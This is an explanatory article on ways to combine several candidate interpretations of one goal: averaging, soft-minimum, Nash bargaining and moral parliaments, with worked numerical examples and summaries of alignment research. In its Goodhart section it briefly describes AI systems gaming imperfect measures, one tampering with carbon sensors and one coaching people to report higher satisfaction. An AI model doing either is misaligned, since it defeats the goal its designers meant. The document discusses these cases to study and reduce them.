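# Nash bargaining, moral parliaments and the soft-minimum as ways to combine candidate utility functions

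## Acting on several candidate versions of one goal

Nash bargaining, moral parliaments and the soft-minimum are three methods for choosing an action when a goal has more than one plausible interpretation. An agent (a person, an institution or an AI system) may learn a goal from familiar cases in which every interpretation leads to the same choice, and then meet a case in which they lead to different choices. It can act on the most likely interpretation alone, or use one of these methods to look for an action that does reasonably well on all of them. The methods draw on bargaining theory, the philosophy of moral uncertainty, and research in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

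### Utility functions

All of these methods start by writing each interpretation as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Utility function*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example in which no ice cream has utility 0, vanilla 5 and chocolate 8. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. A coin flip between chocolate and nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the agent prefers a certain vanilla at 5. If the chance of chocolate rises to 70%, the gamble's expected utility is 5.6 and the agent prefers it to vanilla.

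Doubling all three numbers, or adding 5 to each, would change none of these choices. Only the relative sizes of the steps matter, and here going from vanilla to chocolate is worth 60% as much as going from nothing to vanilla. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. Bangkok is therefore 0.75 when Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 when Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. In general, if u represents the traveller's preferences, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b.

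This freedom is harmless with one utility function but becomes a problem when two have to be combined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers can have identical preferences over all these trips and lotteries even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and only the least bad option for the other. Their utility functions don't show this difference. Adding the two travellers' utilities therefore requires an assumption about the exchange rate between them, and so does adding two utility functions that belong to a single agent.

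### How one goal splits into several

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, the researcher Stuart Armstrong describes an agent whose goal is built on certain features of the world. The agent then finds that those features no longer mean what they did, because its picture of the world has improved or the world has changed. Armstrong calls this "model splintering".

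This can happen to most ordinary concepts because they are bundles of features that usually go together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as its example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because this was easy to observe and the other signs of death (permanent unresponsiveness, a decaying brain) reliably came with it. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient up and about the next day, so a police AI that used the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons.

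Medicine mostly settled on brain death as the one successor to the concept of death, but other concepts have several successors. Armstrong's example in the AXRP interview is temperature, which has at least two, a quantity in physics that relates energy to entropy and the feeling that today is hot. Armstrong warns that physics may be a misleading guide here because its concepts tend to have a single clear successor.

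Armstrong also describes a toy example in which an AI system earns reward for pictures of smiling people, which all contain the word "happy", but not for pictures of unsmiling people, which all contain the word "sad". Later the system becomes able to change the text. The old pictures don't show whether the reward was for the smile or the word, because the two always appeared together. Armstrong's team published a benchmark in which an AI that notices such features separating has to generate several candidates for what its reward could mean.

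The number of candidates is partly a matter of judgement. Armstrong's team also worked with images of one handwritten digit above another, either zero over zero or one over one. Every curve in the image would distinguish the two classes equally well, so the original data are compatible with hundreds of candidates, even though people see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. Only new images, in which some features no longer appear together and others still do, can show which candidates are worth keeping.

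A *candidate utility* is one reading of the goal, written as a utility function. The candidates agree on familiar situations but extend the goal differently to new ones. The agent gives each candidate a *credence*, its probability that the candidate is the right extension, and the credences sum to one.

If two candidates give the same numbers to two familiar outcomes, one better than the other, this fixes a and b, so the candidates share a zero and a unit. Two strangers with unrelated preferences have no such common scale. But the common scale sets no upper limit on the numbers either candidate can give to unfamiliar outcomes, the ones in dispute.

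An agent that doesn't know which candidate utility function is right should often ask someone. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, argued that an agent with a wide range of candidates would put a high value on clarifying questions. Demski agreed up to a point. More detail about human preferences will not always be worth the effort of getting it, and the evidence available to the agent may not distinguish between the remaining candidates. Rules for combining candidates deal with the uncertainty that remains.

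### A budget of 100 units

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. An agent has a goal called "well-being". In every project it has seen, each unit of resource it spent made people report more satisfaction, gave them more control over their own lives and relieved some of their suffering, all in equal measure. Three candidates fit this record:

- A, reported satisfaction, with credence 0.6
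- B, autonomy, with credence 0.3
- C, freedom from suffering, with credence 0.1

The agent now has 100 units to spend on new programmes, each of which serves one candidate and does nothing for the other two. Each candidate's utility equals the number of units spent on its programme. The example deliberately leaves out overlap between the candidates and diminishing returns.

Almost any sensible rule should have the agent take every available *Pareto improvement*, meaning a change that is better for at least one candidate and worse for none. If the agent has left 10 of its 100 units unspent, spending them on anything is a Pareto improvement. Once it has spent all 100, no Pareto improvements are left, because each further unit for one candidate has to come from another. This requirement therefore rules out waste, but it doesn't settle whether to give everything to A or split the money three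 ways.

The most familiar way to choose is to average the candidates' utilities, weighted by credence, and pick the option with the highest average. Philosophers who apply this rule to moral theories call it maximising expected choiceworthiness. If a, b and c are the units spent on the three candidates, the weighted average is 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c.

| Units for A, B, C | Weighted average |
|---|---|
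| 100, 0, 0 | 60 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 46 |
| 34, 33, 33 | 33.6 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 30 |

Moving one unit from B to A adds 0.3 to the total, and moving one from C to A adds 0.5. These gains never shrink, so the agent gives all 100 units to A. B and C receive nothing, even though they have 40% of the credence between them. The outcome would be the same with credences of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

A credence of 0.3 does not entitle a candidate to 30 units. Demski explains that a weight sets the ratio at which the agent trades one candidate against another, not any candidate's share of the resources. Demski roughly estimates that the true utility function needs a weight above 1/2 to be guaranteed any consideration. Suppose all utilities run from 0 to 1. Dropping a candidate with weight 0.6 from 1 to 0 lowers the weighted total by 0.6, and the others can make up at most 0.4 of that. Dropping a candidate with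 weight 0.3 lowers the total by only 0.3, and the others can raise it by as much as 0.7.

A reply under the essay correctly objects that the estimate holds only if utility is roughly linear in resources. If each candidate's utility were instead the square root of the units spent on it, early units would count for more than later ones, and the weighted average would give about 78 units to A, 20 to B and 2 to C. But these diminishing returns have to come from the candidates themselves. As Arbital notes, utility already accounts for diminishing returns, so it makes no sense to apply them again to utility just because the outcome looks lopsided.

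The result also depends on the common scale. If someone measured C's utilities in a unit one tenth the size, each unit of budget spent on C would count as 10 and add 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the total, compared with 0.6 for A. The whole budget would move to C, although C's preferences had not changed.

### Why the average may not be good enough

There is still a serious case for giving everything to A. If the credences and the scale are right, doing so has a higher expected value than any hedge. Demski grants that maximising the expectation would be the best strategy if the true utility function really came from the stated probability distribution. The disagreement is over how far to trust that distribution. The one an actual system uses will be a rough approximation and, Demski adds, may leave out the true utility function altogether.

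Rough approximations are dangerous when an agent optimises hard for them. The resulting loss of true value is here called a *Goodhart effect*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Franklin and colleagues explain that an agent selecting for an imperfect stand-in selects both for the true goal and for the gap between the two. Suppose one option has a true value of 8 and scores 8, while another has a true value of 3 but scores 12 because of measurement error. The agent picks the second option and loses 5 units of true value. The more options it can search, the more likely it is to find one whose score far exceeds its true value. In one example from Franklin and colleagues, an AI system is given the task of cutting carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, and finds that it can do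 so by tampering with the sensors.

The weighted average offers little protection in the well-being example. It puts the full budget behind reported satisfaction, and the cheapest way to raise reported satisfaction may well be to coach people to tick a higher box on the survey. Demski thinks uncertainty gives the agent a fairly weak incentive to hedge, since an average still rewards actions that score terribly on one candidate in exchange for moderate gains on many others. A weighted sum of somewhat wrong utility functions is also somewhat wrong. It may be closer to the truth than any of its parts, and so withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski regards that as a difference of degree.

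In the discussion under the essay, Demski gives a plainer example. An AI has 50% credence that its goal is to make paperclips and 50% that it is to make staples. If it maximises the average of the two utilities, it has no reason to satisfy both goals by turning half the universe into each. Suppose it has 100 units of wire, and each paperclip or staple takes one unit. Making 100 paperclips scores 0.5 × 100 = 50, and so does making 100 staples or 50 of each.

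The AI might instead make something that is partly a paperclip and partly a staple, which Demski calls a "stapleclip". If a stapleclip counts fully as both, making them gives the higher average score only when each takes less than 2 units of wire. At 1.5 units each, the AI can make about 67 of them for a score of 67. At 2.5 units, the score is only 40, so the AI goes back to gambling on one goal and ignoring the other.

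So maximising the average serves several candidates at once only when that happens to give the highest average, with no extra credit for serving more of them. In the well-being example, a joint programme could yield half a unit of utility to each of A, B and C for every unit spent. Spending the whole budget on it would leave every candidate at 50. The average would then be 50, compared with 60 for giving everything to A, so maximising the average would rule out the joint programme.

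Demski expects some overlap between candidates, because they all generalise from the same data and it is hard to fail one completely while satisfying the rest, but doubts that there is enough overlap for a compromise to serve every candidate with little loss to any. Another commenter was more hopeful about cases in which the candidates are rival guesses about what causes the thing people value, because acting on the true cause should tend to raise the other measures too. Both views are unproven guesses about what highly optimised options look like.

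### Rules that are not averages

Demski does not regard any of this as inevitable in decision theory, and mentions a rule that multiplies the candidates' utilities, with credences as exponents. Under that rule, reducing one candidate's utility to zero would never be worthwhile. The rule is closely related to Nash bargaining, and moral parliaments and the soft-minimum also come up in the same discussion.

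The *soft-minimum* evaluates an option mainly by its lowest score among the candidate utility functions, but gives some weight to the other scores. Increasing an adjustable setting, the sharpness, moves the result from near the weighted average to near the strict minimum.

*Nash bargaining* treats the candidate utility functions as parties to a negotiation. It starts from a disagreement point, the utility each would have if they reached no agreement, and picks the option with the largest product of gains over that point, giving more weight to candidates with higher credence.

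A *moral parliament* is an imagined assembly in which each candidate has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and vote, and the agent does what they decide.

A commenter on Demski's essay brought the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament into this discussion, pointing out that expected value is not the only way to aggregate utility functions. The commenter suggested that AI safety could learn from philosophical work on moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct rather than about the facts. The working paper *The parliamentary approach to moral uncertainty* proposes that the right choice under such uncertainty is the one a parliament would reach if each theory had delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. It also uses the parliament as a general framework, in which existing approaches to moral uncertainty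 correspond to parliaments with different rules and procedures.

A moral parliament faces a somewhat different problem when its delegates represent candidate utility functions instead of moral theories. Rival moral theories may not share a set of familiar cases that puts their numbers on one scale, and some don't rank outcomes by numbers at all. Delegates can bargain and vote without a common scale, which is a large part of the parliament's appeal to philosophers. Candidate versions of a single goal are easier to put on a common scale, at least near the familiar cases, so the parliament appeals more because delegates with 30% of the seats have something to bargain with.

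## How the soft-minimum combines candidates

The soft-minimum uses the same utilities and credences as the weighted average and adds one number, the sharpness β. An agent scores each option with

S = −(1/β) log Σ p exp(−βu)

and picks the option with the highest score. Here u is a candidate's utility for the option, p is its credence, the sum runs over all the candidates, and log is the natural logarithm. Because exp(−βu) shrinks quickly as u grows, a well-served candidate adds almost nothing to the sum and a badly served one adds a lot. The logarithm and the minus sign then turn the sum back into a number on the utility scale. If every candidate gives an option 50, the option scores 50 whatever β is.

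When β is close to zero, exp(−βu) is roughly 1 − βu. The weighted sum is then about 1 − βm, where m is the weighted average of the candidates' utilities, and S is approximately m. The next term in the approximation subtracts β/2 times the variance of the utilities, which acts as a penalty for disagreement among the candidates.

When β is very large, the term for the worst-served candidate is much larger than the others. S is then approximately that candidate's utility minus (log p)/β, where p is its credence. As β grows, (log p)/β approaches zero and S approaches the strict minimum, in which credences no longer matter, so a candidate with 1% credence can determine the choice as easily as one with 99%.

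### Why the worst-served candidate steers the choice

Raising one candidate's utility slightly raises S by that candidate's marginal weight. Differentiating the formula gives

w = p exp(−βu) / Σ p exp(−βu)

so the weights are proportional to p exp(−βu) and sum to one. Under the weighted average a candidate's weight is always its credence. Here the weight falls as the candidate does better, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1/β units of utility.

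In the well-being example with β = 0.1, an agent that starts from a split of 60, 30 and 10 units has marginal weights of about 0.03 for A (reported satisfaction), 0.28 for B (autonomy) and 0.69 for C (freedom from suffering). C has more than two thirds of the marginal weight despite having only a tenth of the credence. Moving a unit from A to C raises the score by about 0.66, so the agent keeps moving units until the three weights are equal.

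Equal weights mean that 0.6 exp(−0.1a) = 0.3 exp(−0.1b) = 0.1 exp(−0.1c). Taking logarithms, A must end up 10 × log 2 ≈ 6.9 units ahead of B and 10 × log 6 ≈ 17.9 units ahead of C. With a budget of 100 there is one solution, about 41.6, 34.7 and 23.7 units. Other values of β give other splits:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 67.3 | 32.7 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 49.9 | 36.0 | 14.1 |
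| 0.1 | 41.6 | 34.7 | 23.7 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 32.4 |
| Strict minimum | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A soft-minimum doesn't automatically give every candidate a share. B gets nothing until β passes about 0.007, and C gets nothing until β passes about 0.029.

The soft-minimum also favours options that serve several candidates at once. The joint programme from the earlier example gives each candidate half a unit of utility per unit spent, and an agent maximising the average would spend nothing on it. At β = 0.1, a soft-minimum agent puts about 96 units into the joint programme and 4 into A's own, which gives A a utility of 52 and the other two 48 each.

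Without a joint programme, this protection lowers the weighted average. The split at β = 0.1 averages 37.7, compared with 60 for giving everything to A. If A is the right reading of the goal, the agent achieves 41.6 when it could have achieved 100.

Other permanent compromises have a similar drawback. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) proposed that an AI act on a deliberately fuzzy version of its goal. The researcher Wei Dai objected that this could waste an astronomical amount of resources on values people might have but don't. Armstrong was willing to accept a known loss to avoid a likely disaster, particularly if human values have diminishing returns to resources.

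### A common zero and a common unit

The soft-minimum needs the candidates' utilities to share a unit and a zero, while the weighted average needs only a common unit. Multiplying C's utilities by a constant changes the outcome under both methods. Adding 10 to every utility C assigns would raise the average of every option by the same amount, so it would not change the choice under the weighted average. The soft-minimum would treat C as better served, and at β = 0.1 the agent would cut C's share from 23.7 units to 17.0.

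β depends on the unit too. If the agent wrote all the utilities in units one tenth the size, every number would be ten times larger, and β would have to fall from 0.1 to 0.01 to leave the choices unchanged. A value of β means nothing until someone has said how large a utility gap is worth worrying about. The familiar cases can supply the common zero and unit, but they don't settle β.

### Armstrong's case for averaging

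Armstrong's 2019 essay shows how cautiously a robot can act when it maximises an ordinary average. The robot loses 1 point for each turn it takes to reach a goal on a grid, and unfamiliar objects are in its way. It has learned from labelled examples that people value about one object in six, and it loses 10 points for running over one of those. The expected loss from running over an unknown object is therefore about 1.7 points, which justifies a detour of one turn but not of two. The best route loses 9 points for time and runs over two objects, for an expected score of about −12.3. If people instead value one object in three, the best route runs over only one object.

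A robot that used the strict minimum would treat any object it might hit as valuable if at least one candidate utility function assigned it value. It would take up to ten extra turns to avoid each such object, however unlikely it was that anyone cared about it.

Armstrong later argued against minimum rules directly, using a model in which the agent knows every variable that might matter but not which ones do. The variables fall into three sets:

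- variables that may be valuable, roughly in proportion to their size
- variables that may be necessary, such as the existence of conscious minds
- variables that may be disastrous if they go negative, such as a measure of suffering

Each guess about which variables matter gives one candidate utility. To calculate it, we add up the valuable variables, replace that total with zero if any necessary variable is at or below zero, and then subtract exp(−v) for each dangerous variable v. Armstrong compares the average of these candidates with their strict minimum.

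Under the average, letting one of the N possibly necessary variables fail multiplies the total from the valuable variables by 1 − n/N, where n is the number that really are necessary. Under the strict minimum, one failure reduces that total to zero, because the failed variable is necessary according to at least one candidate. In Armstrong's extreme case, only one of a trillion trillion possibly necessary variables is actually necessary, but an agent using the minimum has to protect all of them as if each were vital.

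An agent that maximises the minimum behaves even worse once a variable has already failed. Suppose the valuable variables total 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the failed variable was necessary. The average is 990 and the minimum is 0. Suppose the agent can then get a one-in-a-million chance of repairing the variable in exchange for cutting the total from 1,000 to 1. The average would drop to about 1, so an averaging agent declines. The minimum would rise from 0 to 0.000001, so an agent maximising the minimum accepts, and there is no limit to how much value it would give up in this way.

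The soft-minimum has a milder version of the same fault. At β = 0.1 the agent declines the offer, which would lower the score from 46 to 1. But it would still give up 900 of the 1,000 units for a 1 in 2,000 chance of repair, because the candidates that lose the 900 units have such high utilities that the loss barely changes the score. At β = 0.001 it would decline that offer too. On this larger scale, the soft-minimum at β = 0.1 is already close to a strict minimum.

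Armstrong concludes more generally that anyone who prefers a minimum must have some reason to think it avoids a problem with the average. Once they can state the problem, they can ask how bad it is and what they would give up to avoid it, then build the answer into the candidates or their weights. Armstrong calls the argument "not fully proven" and concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since the candidates were carefully designed for the average and simply reused for the minimum. A better minimum would need candidates that reflected the likely trade-offs, but designing those takes much the same work as designing a good average.

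The mathematics of the soft-minimum supports Armstrong here. Taking a logarithm doesn't change the ranking of options, so maximising S is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of −exp(−βu). The soft-minimum therefore ranks options by an average of the candidates, after transforming each one to make its losses steeper than its gains. A reply under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* suggests that the best utility function may look like a "smoothmin" of the features people care about. If so, the steeper losses reflect a belief about human values and belong inside the candidates.

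An agent might also want steep losses because it distrusts its own credences, which is much harder to address by improving the average. The *AISC team report*, published in 2023 by the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that the ideal probability distribution over utility functions is unattainable in practice because good priors are hard to specify, the exact distribution may take too much computation, and the actions that look best tend to be far from the cases designers have data on. Someone in this position can tell that the credences are probably wrong, but not in which direction.

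Armstrong allows that people may be so bad at writing down all their trade-offs that a crude minimum is safer in practice than an elaborate average. Neither rule accounts for an important variable that is missing from the list.

A commenter on Armstrong's argument described a case where the minimum seems appropriate. A driver has to cross ground where an opponent has buried a limited number of landmines, some of which may be duds. Averaging works well if the driver can estimate where the mines are. But if the driver knows only that the opponent wants an explosion, it makes sense to prepare for the worst way the mines could be distributed.

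A driver must choose between two roads, one of which is mined. If the driver thinks each road is equally likely to be mined, both have the same average outcome, so the driver may as well take the left road every day. An opponent who notices the habit will mine the left road. Flipping a coin maximises the driver's worst-case chance of safety, because the driver avoids the mine half the time wherever it is. Demski's essay similarly concludes that adversarial cases seem to require random choices.

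An averaging driver could arrive at the coin flip by modelling how the opponent reacts, but that model would have to include the same worst-case reasoning. The commenter is right about opponents, but uncertainty about the meaning of "well-being" is different because nobody chose the true meaning to defeat the agent.

### The soft maximin experiments

In July 2021 Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, reported tests of rules like these on small learning agents. "Soft maximin" means choosing the option with the highest soft-minimum. Each agent learned by trial and error and kept separate estimates of future reward for two objectives, finishing its task quickly and avoiding a side effect. It passed both estimates through a curve that exaggerates losses, added the results and took the action with the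 highest total. The team tried four curves:

- ELA: 1 − exp(−x)
- SFELLA: the same for losses, but log(x + 1) for gains
- LELA: 1 − exp(−x) + x
- SEBA: x for the task and −x² for the side effect

ELA ranks options exactly as a soft-minimum does with β = 1 and equal credences. The others resemble the soft-minimum less closely and respond more to gains.

The tasks used tiny grids. In two of them, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and might drop one, which either broke or lay there until the agent picked it up. In Sokoban, the agent had to move a box out of its way without getting it permanently stuck in a corner. In Doors, it could take a short cut but was supposed to close the doors behind it. The baseline was an earlier thresholded rule, which first meets a set safety level for the side effect and then maximises the task reward.

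Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, gave revised scores, averaged over 5,000 training episodes and 100 repetitions:

| Task | SFELLA | Thresholded rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
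| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA's clear win was in the breakable bottles task because it learned faster, but the thresholded rule had caught up by the end of training. SFELLA did badly in Sokoban, although the first version of the paper had given it a score of 11.06, slightly ahead of the thresholded rule.

SFELLA's advantage also depended on applying the curve to estimates of total future reward. When Smith and colleagues applied it to each reward as it arrived, SFELLA no longer beat the thresholded rule on breakable bottles and did much worse than that rule in Doors.

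The plain sum looks weak in the table mainly because its weights were wrong. The benchmark score is also a weighted sum, in which one unit of side effect counts for 10 to 50 units of task reward. When the team multiplied the side-effect reward by 100, the plain sum scored 6.05, 27.42, 3.95 and 10.86 on the four tasks, beating the thresholded rule's original score on each. SFELLA was also sensitive to scale, and scored 10.92 in Sokoban with a multiplier of 10. These results fit Armstrong's view that an average does well once it includes the right trade-offs. They also show why a soft-minimum is useful, since a designer often won't know that the multiplier should be 100.

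The experiments provide little evidence about Goodhart effects. Smith and colleagues suggested that an agent would put less pressure on any single measure if no objective could dominate, but they didn't test this. They also warned that a strict minimum could leave an agent with many objectives unable to act, because almost any action will be worse than doing nothing on at least one of them. They proposed that the agent ask a person when the curved rule vetoes an action that the plain sum would choose and no other usable plan is left.

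The team later tested agents that had to gather food, drink and gold. An agent using the plain sum ended up gathering only one resource. An agent using the exponential curve kept food and drink in balance but gathered little gold, and once the reward for gold was high enough, raising it further made the agent visit the gold less often. The exponential curve is nearly flat for large gains, so once the agent had a little gold, more added almost nothing to its score. An agent using SFELLA gathered far more gold and only slightly less food and drink. Other researchers have since tried worst-case rules on groups of learned reward models.

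SFELLA did better with gold because it uses a logarithm for gains, which keeps rising however large the gain becomes. Adding up logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the underlying numbers, and Nash bargaining is based on multiplying gains.

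## How Nash bargaining combines candidates

The idea of multiplying gains comes from a barter example in *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Two people, Bill and Jack, each own a few small objects and have no money. Nash listed what every object was worth to each of them and picked the trade with the largest product of gains. In that trade, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60.

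Maximizing the sum of the gains instead of their product would lead to a different trade. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so leaving it with Bill raises the total from 17 to 18. The gains are then 14 and 4, and the product drops to 56. Bill could also give up only the book. The total is again 18, but all of it goes to Bill, so the product is zero.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replaced the people with moral theories, and the same substitution works for candidate utilities. A bargaining problem then consists of:

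- the options, including every lottery over them
- each candidate's expected utility u for each option
- the credence p in each candidate
- a disagreement point, which gives each candidate a fallback utility d

The agent considers only options that leave no candidate below its fallback. Among these it picks the one with the highest Nash product,

N = Π (u − d)^p

where Π means multiplying over all the candidates. In the well-being example, the simplest fallback is zero, which is what every candidate gets if the agent spends nothing. Other fallbacks give other answers, and candidates inside a single agent have no obvious equivalent of Bill and Jack going home with their own things.

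### Why multiply?

Plenty of other formulas would also favour balanced outcomes. Nash's argument for the product is that no other rule meets four conditions, which Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list in roughly these terms:

- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities doesn't change the choice (scale invariance).
- No available option is a Pareto improvement on the chosen one.
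- If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they end up with equal utility (symmetry).
- Removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the choice (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

The last condition is the least obvious. Nash defended it by arguing that two people who would settle on a certain bargain should also be willing to agree beforehand to ignore some of the others. They would then have fewer bargains to choose from but would still settle on the same one.

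The proof for two parties starts by setting both fallbacks to zero and rescaling the utilities so that the option with the largest product is worth 1 to each party. No available option can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one were worth 2 to one party and 0.3 to the other, for example, a lottery with a 10% chance of that option and a 90% chance of (1, 1) would be worth 1.1 and 0.93. The product of those utilities is about 1.02, which is greater than 1, so (1, 1) would not have had the largest product.

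All the options therefore lie on or below the line where the two utilities add up to 2. Nash draws a large square around them that has one side on this line and is symmetric between the two parties. If everything in the square were available, symmetry would require equal utilities, and the ban on missed Pareto improvements would then require (1, 1). The real options all lie in the square and include (1, 1), so by independence the parties still choose (1, 1) when the rest of the square is removed. Undoing the rescaling turns (1, 1) back into the option with the largest product.

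These conditions treat the parties as equals, so they don't explain why the exponents are credences. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, notes that without symmetry the other conditions allow a family of rules in which each gain has a positive exponent. One way to get these exponents is to imagine ten equal bargainers, six for A, three for B and one for C. The product of their gains is a⁶b³c, which ranks options in the same order as a^0.6 b^0.3 c^0.1.

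It follows, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, that two identical theories have the same effect on the product as one theory with their combined credence. But an agent that simply follows its most likely candidate would switch from A to B, which has credence 0.3, if someone divided A into three almost identical versions with credence 0.2 each.

### Dividing the budget

The logarithm of the Nash product, which ranks options in the same order, is Σ p log(u − d). Differentiating it gives each candidate's marginal weight,

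w = p / (u − d)

A candidate's weight is its credence divided by its gain so far. With a fallback of zero, the agent in the well-being example moves units between the programmes until 0.6/a = 0.3/b = 0.1/c. The units add up to 100, so A gets 60, B gets 30 and C gets 10.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove the two-candidate version of this result. If there are only two basic options, each candidate prefers a different one, and the fallback is each candidate's worst outcome, each option gets a share equal to the credence in the candidate that prefers it. The proportions depend on both the fallback and the straight-line trade-off between candidates.

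| Units for A, B, C | Weighted average | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 80, 15, 5 | 53 | 36.7 |
| 60, 30, 10 | 46 | 40.7 |
| 41.6, 34.7, 23.7 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

A candidate's marginal weight grows without limit as its gain approaches zero. So if the agent can give every candidate some gain, it never leaves any candidate at its fallback, however low that candidate's credence. The soft-minimum does not guarantee this when β is small.

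The division also stays the same if some of the parties renegotiate their shares while the others keep theirs. If C keeps its 10 units and A and B divide the other 90 again, their credences of 0.6 and 0.3 still give them 60 and 30. This condition comes from the economist Terje Lensberg. Treutlein finds it very appealing, and it can replace independence in the symmetric version of Nash's argument.

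The joint programme gives every candidate half a unit per unit spent. When it is available, the agent puts 80 units into it and 20 into A's own programme. A still gets 60, while B and C each get 40, which is more than they got without it. The soft-minimum at β = 0.1 gave a more equal result.

### Giraffes and canaries

In Kaczmarek and colleagues' "Mining Safari" case, a quarry has flooded, trapping 10 giraffes in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B. If the agent blocks one shaft, every animal in it survives and every animal in the other dies. If the agent blocks neither, some of each survive, and if the agent tries to block both, they all die. The agent gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

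| Option | Singer | Kagan | Average | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 10 | 10 | **10** | 10 |
| Block B | 20 | 5 | **12.5** | 5 | 10 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 | 12 | 8 | **11.3** |
| Block both, partly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a fallback of zero, the three rules select different options. The average is highest for saving the canaries, because that scores so highly on Singer's view, and the minimum is highest for saving the giraffes, because only that option scores 10 on both views. The Nash product is highest for blocking neither shaft, and no lottery over the options has a higher product. Kaczmarek and colleagues also select blocking neither shaft, but their fallback is a coin toss between the two views' favourite options.

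The average and the Nash product disagree here because of the values in the paper's table, which don't seem to match the story. In the story, blocking neither shaft saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, which should be worth 18 on Singer's view and 9 on Kagan's, but the table has 16 and 8. With the higher values, the average would favour blocking neither, as the Nash product does.

The soft-minimum can favour any of the three options, depending on β. With the table's numbers, it favours blocking B when β is below about 0.025, blocking neither when β is between that and about 0.30, and blocking A when β is higher. It therefore agrees with the Nash product over a wide middle range, but someone has to choose a β in that range.

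In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, one of the options is already a good compromise. The three options are worth (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) to two candidates, and the fallback is worth zero to both. When the first candidate's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7, the Nash product and the credence-weighted average both favour the middle option. The average gives that option 0.7 and gives each of the others the credence of the candidate that prefers it, which is below 0.7 in this range.

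The rules choose differently only when one candidate is more likely than that. At a credence of 0.8, averaging chooses (1, 0) outright. The Nash agent prefers a lottery with a one-third chance of (1, 0) and a two-thirds chance of the compromise, which gives the two candidates expected utilities of 0.8 and about 0.47. The strict minimum favours the compromise at every credence. So ordinary averaging already finds a nearly-as-good compromise when one exists and the credences are fairly even.

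### Three averages

Each of these rules can be written as a credence-weighted average. They differ in what they do to a candidate's utility before averaging:

| Rule | What it averages | Marginal weight |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | u | p |
| Nash product | log(u − d) | p / (u − d) |
| Soft-minimum | −exp(−βu) | proportional to p exp(−βu) |

The logarithm and the exponential both flatten as a candidate does better, so an extra unit counts for more when a candidate is doing badly. The logarithm depends on ratios, so for two candidates with equal credence, doubling one gain from 5 to 10 makes up for halving the other from 80 to 40. The exponential depends on differences, so a gap of 10 units has the same effect on the relative weights whether the candidates are at 10 and 20 or at 1,010 and 1,020.

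The difference becomes clear when the budget changes size:

| Budget | Nash product | Soft-minimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 3, 1 | 8.5, 1.5, 0 |
| 100 | 60, 30, 10 | 41.6, 34.7, 23.7 |
| 1,000 | 600, 300, 100 | 341.6, 334.7, 323.7 |

A soft-minimum agent ignores C when little is at stake and treats all three candidates almost equally when a lot is at stake. If the designer chose β for decisions of one size, the agent will behave quite differently on decisions of another size. The Nash shares stay the same as long as the fallback does. But the soft-minimum can score any option, whereas the logarithm is undefined when a candidate falls below its fallback.

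### Choosing without a common unit

If we multiply one candidate's gains by a constant k, the Nash product of every option is multiplied by k^p, so the ranking doesn't change. Measuring C's utilities in a unit one tenth the size moved the whole budget to C under the weighted average. Under the Nash rule, the same change multiplies every product by 10^0.1, or about 1.26, and the agent still spends 60, 30 and 10 units.

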